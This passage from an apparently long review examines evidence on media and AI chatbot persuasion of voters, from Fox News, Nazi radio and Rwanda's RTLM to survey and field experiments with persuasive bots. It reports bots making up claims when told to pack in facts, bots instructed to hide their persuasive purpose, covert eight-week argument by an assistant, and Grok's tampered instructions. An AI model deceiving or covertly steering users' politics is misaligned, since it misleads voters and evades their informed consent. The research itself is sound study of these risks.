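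Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have taken the action without it.

In their worked example, a campaign mails reminders to vote and turnout rises by 1 percentage point. The reminder reached 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a treatment group of 1,000 people, 100 received the reminder, and about 20 of them would not otherwise have voted. The mailing produced 10 extra voters, half of the 20 it could have persuaded.

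The arithmetic assumes that recipients were typical of the whole group. If the reminders mostly reached people who seldom vote, so that 50 of the 100 recipients would not have voted without one, the same 10 extra voters would be only 20% of those open to persuasion. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows formally that the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

The estimated persuasion rate also depends on how researchers define the audience. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% of a smaller sample recorded a full half-hour of it in a viewing diary. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican by the broader measure, and 11 to 28% by the stricter one. The number of extra Republican votes is the same in both cases.

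DellaVigna and Gentzkow also calculated persuasion rates for newspapers. One study they reviewed covers American counties from 1869 to 1928, a period that includes the war with Spain. Turnout was about 70% with a local newspaper and 69% without one, a persuasion rate of 12.9%. Newspapers of Hearst's era could therefore change behaviour, though getting people to vote is different from getting them to want a war. In a study of endorsements in the 2000 election, the *New York Times*' predictable support for Al Gore had a rate of 2%, while a surprising endorsement in Denver had a rate of 6.5%. Readers seem to discount advice they could have predicted.

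### German radio before and after 1933

Fox's slant changed little during the study period. In Germany, a radio network changed sides within weeks, which allowed a stronger test.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared the growth of the Nazi vote in areas with and without access to radio, which depended largely on how well the signal reached them. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it over its opponents, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. By the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete, the effect of radio had reversed.

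Fixed differences between areas with good and poor reception can't easily explain why the effect changed direction between January and March 1933. Areas with good reception may have been closer to cities, for instance, where the Nazis were weaker for other reasons, but a town's distance from a city did not change over those months.

The relationship between radio reception and Nazi support could have changed direction for reasons unrelated to the broadcasts. The new government also banned opposition newspapers, arrested Communists and let stormtroopers attack its opponents. If this intimidation was worse in places with good reception, its effect would look like an effect of radio. The reversal is still stronger evidence than a single comparison, because a rival explanation has to account for the relationship both before and after the change.

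After the Nazis consolidated power, their radio propaganda helped recruit party members and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been high and backfired where it had been low. A national average would have hidden these opposite effects.

### Hills and hate radio in Rwanda

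Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to kill them. An international tribunal convicted the station's founders of genocide. Whether, and by how much, the broadcasts increased the killing is a separate question.

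Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how broadcasts by the radio station RTLM affected participation in the genocide. RTLM had two transmitters, one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and one in the capital, Kigali. He used mapping software to predict which 90-metre squares of land could receive the signal, then calculated the share of each village that had coverage. The transmitters were not placed at random, since Mount Muhe was in an extremist stronghold. He therefore compared villages only with others in the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude, terrain and distance from a transmitter. The remaining differences in coverage came mostly from whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter.

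David Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence in the Rwandan genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised crimes, mainly by militias, and 432,000 for crimes by ordinary civilians. Across 1,065 villages, full coverage by the radio station RTLM was associated with 62 to 69% more prosecutions than no coverage. He estimated that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of the total.

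Many of these people may never have heard the station, since militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had reception. He attributed about 16,000 of the extra militia members to this spillover from RTLM and 6,000 to reception in their own villages. This resembles the two-step flow, with listeners recruiting people face to face.

Prosecutions could be a misleading measure if radio access in general helped witnesses to come forward afterwards. Yanagizawa-Drott checked this with Radio Rwanda, the state station, which broadcast far less extreme material and stayed on the air after the genocide. Its signal coverage had no significant effect on prosecutions.

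### Testing the objections to the Rwanda estimate

Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that his estimate therefore rests on a poor substitute for exposure. In Germany, Adena and colleagues could check signal strength against radio subscriptions. In Rwanda, 34% of households owned a radio, although coverage reached only about 20% of the population. Rwandans also listened in bars and at the homes of radio owners. Studies of Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios into the fields. Danning suggests that if Rwandans did the same, many would have had better reception on the slopes where they worked than at home. One militia member listened from the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

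This is a good reason to doubt the size of the estimate, but it doesn't imply that the true effect was smaller. If many people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the villages being compared differed less in actual exposure than in mapped reception. That would normally make an effect harder to detect and the estimate too low. The objection would imply a smaller effect only if the errors followed a pattern. Danning raises one possibility, that the terrain that affected reception may also have affected where people chose to live.

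Danning also tested whether radio coverage helps to predict violence. Given two randomly chosen villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model ranked the more violent one higher 64.4% of the time with the radio variable and 64.5% of the time without it. Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the variable.

The test is too demanding because a real cause can be useless for prediction. Knowing whether a town had Fox News would barely help predict which of two towns voted more Republican, since towns differ by tens of points for other reasons. Yet a half-point shift in every town with Fox News adds up to many votes. Danning's result does count against the claim that radio was the main reason some villages were more violent than others.

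In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus disputes the view that radio drove the genocide. He argues that the genocide was national, but RTLM's signal probably did not reach the whole country, and that most of the killing was over before the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts, which date from mid-May onwards. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said officials or groups of violent men had recruited them in person.

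Straus makes a strong case that radio alone did not drive the genocide. His evidence does less to rule out Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%, since 15% of perpetrators said that radio did lead them to take part. A man recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM could also truthfully answer that radio had nothing to do with his decision. Perpetrators can also be wrong about their own motives, or lie about them.

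The evidence on broadcasts is thin as well. Only four of the 34 transcripts that Straus analysed definitely come from the first month, when most of the killing happened. To test whether violence began earlier where RTLM could be heard, he had to guess at its range, partly from a technician's testimony that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali. Rwanda's broadcasting agency later told Yanagizawa-Drott that the Mount Muhe transmitter was ten times as powerful.

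*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024) is the most serious challenge to the 51,000 figure. Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton used what they describe as more accurate measures of both coverage and participation. They found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest the broadcasts helped create the critical mass of people needed to start the killing. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect, but an estimate that fades when the measurements improve is unreliable. RTLM probably brought the killing forward in some places, but how many people it drew in remains unsettled.

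### What would count as a natural experiment on AI

To study AI in the same way, a researcher would need people whose access to a chatbot, or the answers it gave them, differed for reasons unrelated to their politics. The researcher would also need to know how those people voted, or at least their political opinions.

A chatbot launched in some towns before others would be the closest match to the staggered spread of Fox News. But OpenAI released ChatGPT across the United States on a single day in November 2022, so no American town had it years before its neighbours. Access does differ between countries, but governments that block foreign chatbots, such as China's, often do so for political reasons, which makes it hard to separate the effect of chatbots from existing political differences.

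Italy is a better natural experiment. Its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy concerns unrelated to how Italians voted, so a researcher could compare changes in Italian opinion with changes in France or Spain. But people could get round the block with a virtual private network, few Italians used chatbots for politics at the time, and anything else that happened in Italy that month could distort the result.

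Chatbot outages occur at effectively random times, but they usually last only hours and users can switch to a competitor. An outage on polling day might show whether chatbots help people find their polling station, but not the effect of months of political conversation.

A sudden change in a chatbot's instructions would be more like the German case, because the audience stays the same while the message changes. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that the country's white farmers are victims of a planned extermination. xAI said someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users did not cause the change, so researchers could in principle compare the views of Grok users and users of other chatbots before and after it.

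The episode would still make a poor experiment. The remarks were so out of place that many users must have taken them for a malfunction, and news coverage quickly spread the story to people who had never used Grok. The episode lasted only a day or so, and measuring its effect would take surveys of the same users just before and just after, which nobody knew in advance to run. A subtle change that lasted for months would be more likely to persuade people and less likely to attract attention. Velez and colleagues deliberately created that situation in their eight-week experiment, using random assignment.

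*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies how a sudden political event affected chatbot conversations, rather than how chatbots affect politics. It compares conversations just before and just after news organisations called the 2024 American presidential election. Political conversations became more common both inside and outside the United States, while changes in the opinions and emotions people expressed were concentrated among American users. So if users' politics shift when a chatbot changes, and an important political event happened in the same week, the event may have changed both the conversations and the opinions.

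Even a well-timed accident might have too small an effect to detect. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 was a request for a voting recommendation. If a chatbot reached 30% of a town's adults, a tenth of those discussed the election with it, and it moved their votes by 5 points, the town's result would shift by 0.15 points. That is less than half the smallest estimate for Fox News, which took data from more than 9,000 towns to measure. Finding no effect in a smaller study would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots could not swing a close race.

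Researchers still need records of how many people in each place used each chatbot and when. Companies hold these records but rarely publish them in such detail. Researchers also need a dated history of changes in the chatbots' political answers. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions, which would reveal when the answers become more politicised. These audits would provide the dates, as cable companies' channel lists did for Fox. Opinion data would have to come from a panel of voters who agreed to share their chat logs. Interviewers would question them regularly, as they did voters in Erie County, so that a baseline already existed when a chatbot's answers changed.

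## Survey experiments on AI persuasion

Events that happen to expose some voters to a persuasive chatbot but not others are rare, and their effects are hard to detect. Researchers can instead pay people to talk to a chatbot that argues for one side. These survey experiments supply most of the evidence on how persuasive AI is, and four matter most here. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three, and Hause Lin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the fourth.

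In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a bot for about ten minutes, then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. A point on this scale is not a percentage point of the vote. An average rise of 10 points could mean that one person in ten swung from total opposition to total support, or that everyone warmed a little to a policy, in which case someone who moved from 20 to 30 would still vote against it.

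### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers instructed 19 AI models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants needed only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

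Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. With GPT-4o, conversation moved opinion 41% further than the message did, and with GPT-4.5 it moved opinion 52% further, or about 10 points against 7. So the short message produced most of the effect, and a campaign can deliver one far more easily than a nine-minute chat.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which are roughly the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds, seem to matter more than size. Giving the bot information about the participant added only 0.4 points, which is a reason to doubt claims that AI swings elections by tailoring its message to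 each voter.

Hackenburg's team also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. An investigator therefore can't rule out effective AI persuasion just because a suspect lacked access to the leading models.

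The most persuasive of eight prompts told the bot to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that relied on psychological techniques, such as framing the argument around the listener's moral values, moved opinion less than the plain instruction.

Persuasiveness has not risen sharply since then. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same facts-and-evidence prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Their participants moved by 12.6 points, compared with 11.8 for the strongest GPT-4o version in the earlier experiments. The comparison is rough and probably favors the newer model, because they used only issues on which persuasion had already worked well.

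### The price of packing in facts

Bots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using an AI model with web search and found 81% of them accurate. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling the newer GPT-4o to pack in facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a bot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. The average bot made fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

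An additional test suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When told to use fabricated information, one large model made slightly more false claims than it did under the ordinary facts prompt, but it was no more persuasive. More likely, a bot pushed to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts making it up.

Participants were poor judges of which claims were true. In Hackenburg's later experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant felt that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). If a chatbot told voters falsehoods before an election, that alone would be weak evidence that it changed votes, because a truthful bot with as many arguments might have moved them just as far. Whether the voters felt deceived would not settle the question either.

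### Candidates in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether bots could change people's choice of candidate during real campaigns. American participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), and wrote about the policy or candidate's personal quality that mattered most to them. They then had a three-round conversation with a bot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. The team ran similar experiments before Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election in 2025.

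In the United States, participants (2,306) ended up 2.9 points apart, depending on which bot they had talked to. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and 9.9 points in Poland (2,118 participants). Canadians who had talked to the bot supporting Mark Carney were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for his party than those who had talked to the bot supporting Pierre Poilievre.

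David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than one would expect from video ads. The comparison needs care because ad studies usually compare people who saw an ad with people who did not, while Lin's experiments on candidates had no neutral group. The 2.9-point effect is the difference between two groups that bots had pushed in opposite directions. If both bots were equally effective, each moved people by only about 1.5 points.

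Changes in stated votes are easier to compare with advertising. The pro-Harris bot raised the share of participants intending to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump bot raised his share by 1.4 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one point. The bots' effects were only slightly larger, and participants spent about eight minutes with them. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested did no better than a video.

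The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States because voters there knew the candidates less well. Few Americans still had no opinion of Trump in 2024. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those who talked to a bot arguing for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to a bot arguing against it. Even strong opponents moved by 14.8 points relative to a control group whose bot did not try to persuade them. An AI campaign would therefore be a more plausible explanation for a surprising result in an obscure referendum than in a presidential race.

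Lin's team also confirmed by random assignment that much of the bots' persuasive effect came from facts. When they told the bots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people of proven persuasive skill to see what AI adds to what a skilled human could do. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 British participants, who were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine.

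The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. Another group consisted of 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

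| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual persuader reliably did better than the AI average. The AI normally averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

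The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, so AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say rather than how well it says it. That advantage would carry over to a chat window, where people put up with long replies, but might not carry over to text messages or a doorstep conversation.

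The set-up may also have hampered the humans. They could not paste in prepared text or begin typing until their partner had replied, and they were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a trusted local politician might be more persuasive.

### Signatures and donations

All the effects described so far are on what people say. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study also measured what people did. In it, 14,779 British adults talked to a bot about one of ten real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, they also led people to give an extra 4.9% of a cash bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

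Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.18. Neither this nor the first experiment's 0.05 was statistically different from zero. But both estimates are very imprecise because they come from only a handful of bots. The first experiment's 0.05, based on 15 data points, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second's 0.18, based on eight, with one from about −0.6 to 0.8.

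The results for the facts-and-evidence prompt are better evidence that a prompt can change opinion more without changing action more. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly generated prompts, but the two raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, it raised signing by 16.2 points, while the strongest of the eight strategies raised it by 23.7. That strategy let the bot use all the techniques at once, including asking people for small commitments and helping them plan when and how to act.

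Opinions may still affect actions, since the bots changed both, but ranking chatbots by their effect on opinion, as most studies do, may not tell us which would gain the most votes. The problem is probably worse for turnout than for the choice between candidates. Voters already in the polling booth have to pick someone, and usually pick the candidate they prefer, but people who agree with a cause often fail to turn out, just as they often fail to sign.

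AI also beat professionals at prompting action. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, either a bot or one of 18 canvassers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The bot raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

### Paid attention and missing opponents

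These studies show that the conversations caused the changes, but only among people who had signed up to take surveys and were paid to take part. One referee pointed out in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than most voters. Hackenburg's team calls people's willingness to hold such conversations outside a survey a "critical bottleneck".

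Survey experiments cannot remove this limit because they guarantee exposure to the message. To remove the limit, researchers have to leave people free to ignore the message, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week experiment.

The participants also heard only one side. Lin's experiments had bots for both candidates, but each person talked to only one. Vargiu and Nai note that in real campaigns many conflicting messages compete for attention, and people can ignore any of them. If two parties ran equally good bots that reached equal numbers of voters, the effects could cancel out. A survey experiment could easily add an opposing bot, but researchers would still have to guess how often voters hear from each side, and in what order. None of the four studies here measures how much of the effect remains after the other side replies.

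### Are participants being polite?

Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. This demand effect could inflate the results, because a conversation with a bot that praises one candidate for eight minutes makes the desired answer fairly obvious. The risk therefore depends partly on what researchers tell people beforehand. The publisher's press release (Nature Asia, 2025) says that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, however, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards.

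Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to talk to the same bot with no label, with a prominent notice that it was an AI, or with that notice plus the bot's instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. The notice alone did not change the bot's persuasive effect, probably because at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to a machine. Revealing the instructions cut the effect from about 13 points to 6.3.

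Spelling out the desired answer halved the effect. If participants had mainly been trying to please, it should have increased the effect or left it unchanged. Some people may have understated how far they had moved to avoid looking gullible, but that would suggest the usual estimates are too low for this group rather than too high. The experiment also suggests that a campaign that openly declares its purpose would persuade less than the headline figures imply, though still noticeably.

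Some experiments also asked participants to give up an email address or a bonus. Someone who only wants to seem agreeable has more reason to hesitate over that than over moving a slider. But the amounts were small, and participants were still in a study run by the people they might have wanted to please. These experiments make it hard to believe that politeness explains the whole effect, but they don't show exactly how much of it is politeness.

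### How much is left after a month, or ten

Researchers have recontacted participants in several studies, and the effects shrank every time.

| Study | Effect at once | Time until follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 points (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | About 13 points | 5 weeks | About 5 points |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2.9 points | Over a month | 26–34%, depending on the method |
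| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (AI) | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (humans) | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | 0.4 points |

The American figure is less certain than it looks. The higher estimate, 34%, comes from a regression that tests whether the people whose answers changed most during the conversation still showed the largest changes a month later. Lin and colleagues chose this method in advance because it can detect lasting effects with fewer participants. But it compares people who reacted differently to the conversation, and those reactions were not randomly assigned.

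Directly comparing everyone who had talked to the pro-Harris bot with everyone who had talked to the pro-Trump bot preserves random assignment. By this comparison, 26% of the initial effect remained at follow-up, or about three-quarters of a point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pro-Harris bot still had a detectable effect on stated votes at follow-up, but the pro-Trump bot did not. The evidence for persistence is much stronger in the British studies, where the initial effects were larger.

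The longest follow-up is from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead, which had been 4 to 8 points, had shrunk to 1.5. Neither the bot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

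The researchers argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as politeness, since few people would remember what answer a researcher had wanted. That is a good argument about the part of the effect that lasted, but about six-sevenths of it did not. The part that disappeared may have included some persuasion that wore off and some responses that never reflected persuasion.

The decay limits which claims about elections these results can support. One conversation in the last week of a campaign could plausibly affect a vote, but one in January should have little effect on a vote in November. Regular conversations might renew the effect or add to it, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

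### What people say they will do in the booth

None of the four studies recorded actual votes. Lin's participants said whom they would choose if the election were held that day, and how likely they were to vote. Among Americans who were not already certain to vote, those who talked to a bot on their own side rated themselves 4 to 5 points more likely to turn out than those who talked to a bot for the opponent. There was no such overall gain in Canada. People often say they will vote and then don't, so even the American result may not mean higher turnout. The referee quoted earlier raised the same problem, and warned against drawing conclusions about election outcomes from a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale.

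The petitions and donations are partial evidence against the objection that AI persuasion changes only what people say. But participants could sign or donate on the page in front of them as soon as the conversation ended. A voter has to remember to act on a particular day, perhaps weeks later, after hearing from everyone else. In the United States, researchers can check public records to see whether a participant voted, but not how, because the ballot is secret. To measure vote choice without relying on what people report, they have to send messages to some neighbourhoods and not others, then compare the official counts.

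## Field experiments on campaigns and chatbots

Political scientists were running field experiments on ordinary campaigning long before chatbots. They send leaflets to some precincts or households but not others, or knock on only some doors, then compare how the two groups vote. Close to a general election, they usually find almost no difference. Voters in these studies can throw the leaflet away, and they also hear from the other side. An AI system that tried to win votes during a campaign would face the same conditions, so these studies are a good baseline for it.

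### Receiving a message and accepting it

The American political scientist John Zaller set out the usual way of thinking about persuasion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. For a message to change a person's opinion, the person must first receive it, meaning that they come across it and take it in, and then accept it. If 10% of voters receive a message and 20% of those accept it, it persuades 2% of voters.

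Survey experiments get nearly all participants to talk to the chatbot, so they measure how much the conversation persuades people but not how many would choose to have it. Chen and colleagues criticised research on AI persuasion for this gap. They estimated by simulation that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for standard campaign methods. But a campaign could persuade few voters at that price, because so few people are willing to start the conversation.

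Zaller also predicted who would take each step. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know enough to notice and reject messages that conflict with their values. If he was right, the voters who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to move. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested this on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. As predicted, better-informed voters received more of the campaign's messages. Among the third of voters who knew most about the campaign, 65% could say where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the third who knew least. Contrary to the prediction, well-informed voters were no more likely than others to fall in line with their existing leanings. So receiving and accepting seem to be separate steps, but it is less certain that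 attentive voters resist more.

Zaller has since revised part of his theory. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he accepts later evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those opinions little weight when they vote. People can therefore receive and accept a message without it changing the election result.

### What campaigns achieved before chatbots

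The most thorough baseline is Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which pools 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones, run in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. Its best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and visits on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. The earlier studies imply that contact in the last two months persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading. In the experiments that compared whole precincts, and so did not rely on survey answers, the average effect was −0.02 percentage points.

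In the new experiments, Working America's canvassers confirmed that the right person had come to the door before starting either the persuasive script or an unrelated one, so everyone in the comparison had a face-to-face conversation. The persuasive script asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months before the 2016 election, the average effect was still only −0.005 SD, and failure to receive the message cannot explain that result.

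Kalla and Broockman blame the second step. They argue that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard from the news nearly everything a canvasser could tell them, and most choose by the party label on the ballot. Consistent with this explanation, they found that campaign contact did change votes in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and on ballot measures. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points.

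Timing also matters. Four of the studies measured the effect of early contact twice, and three of those tried the same tactic again late in the race. The table gives the change in support in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
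| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically different from zero. The effect of the television ads disappeared within a week. Most survey experiments on AI are like the measurements in the first column, because they record opinion as soon as the conversation ends and often far from any election. A reader with only the first column would have expected canvassing to move the Ohio Senate race by nearly 6 points.

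The two sides cancelling each other out cannot explain the weak effects here, though it is an old explanation for weak campaign effects and critics also raised it about the Erie County study. Opponents did not know which voters were in the treatment group, so both groups went on receiving the same opposing messages, and a gain from one side's campaigning should have shown up.

These experiments measure the effect of an additional contact on people already living through a campaign. They don't show what would happen if one party stopped campaigning or chose a different candidate, so we can't conclude from them whether campaigns matter overall. They also don't prove that chatbots would have as little effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' text conversations, AI moved opinion nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. But doubling a near-zero effect still gives a very small one, and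 a chatbot would have to overcome the same party loyalties.

### Taking the ads away

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested a stream of ads rather than one extra leaflet. Their experiment with Meta, which owns both platforms, included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Facebook users who kept the political ads saw an average of 23 a week.

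Removing the ads had no detectable effect on people's political knowledge, polarisation, ratings of the candidates or turnout. The experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than 0.024 standard deviations in Donald Trump's favourability.

The ads may have had little effect partly because they rarely reached persuadable voters. Although campaigns had the data to target undecided voters, each party showed its ads mainly to its own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already made up their minds. Of the presidential ad impressions in people's feeds, 46% were requests for donations and only 26% were attempts to persuade.

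Ads with "no detectable effect" may still have been worth buying. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 30 net votes per extra $1,000 of one party's advertising, while an earlier estimate for television is about 6 votes per $1,000. Facebook ads could be several times as cost-effective as television, and the effect might still go undetected in this experiment, the most precise of its kind.

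Political ads also have small effects when people cannot ignore them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 survey experiments with 34,000 participants during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they had people watch one or two real campaign ads, or a car insurance ad, then answer questions about the candidates. Across 49 political ads, the average effect was 0.05 points on a five-point scale of how favourably people saw the candidate. The effect on intended vote was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in contested and safe states, and for attack ads and positive ones.

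Ads have weak effects in the field partly because people miss them, and partly because they often fail to persuade people who do see them. Ads about famous presidential candidates moved few people even when researchers guaranteed that they watched. Chatbots, by contrast, do well at persuading people in survey experiments, but it is unclear how much of this effect would remain if nobody were paid to talk politics.

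Coppock and colleagues also show why a single striking study deserves little trust. Their weekly estimates varied by chance, and one week's ad seemed to move a candidate's rating by half a point. If journals had published only the weeks with significant results, readers would have seen a few large effects, some in the wrong direction, and theorists would have tried to explain them.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

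The experiment by Velez and colleagues tests both steps for chatbots. They built an assistant that worked like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and in the summer of 2026 emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who already used another company's AI could start by giving the new assistant a summary of their preferences.

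For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instructions about universal basic income (UBI). The researchers paid participants to use it for everyday tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, because people may be more easily persuaded by something they know and trust. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. Of these, 1,422 got the eight weeks of hidden argument, 1,106 used the ordinary assistant throughout, and 632 used the ordinary assistant and then had the one openly persuasive conversation. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

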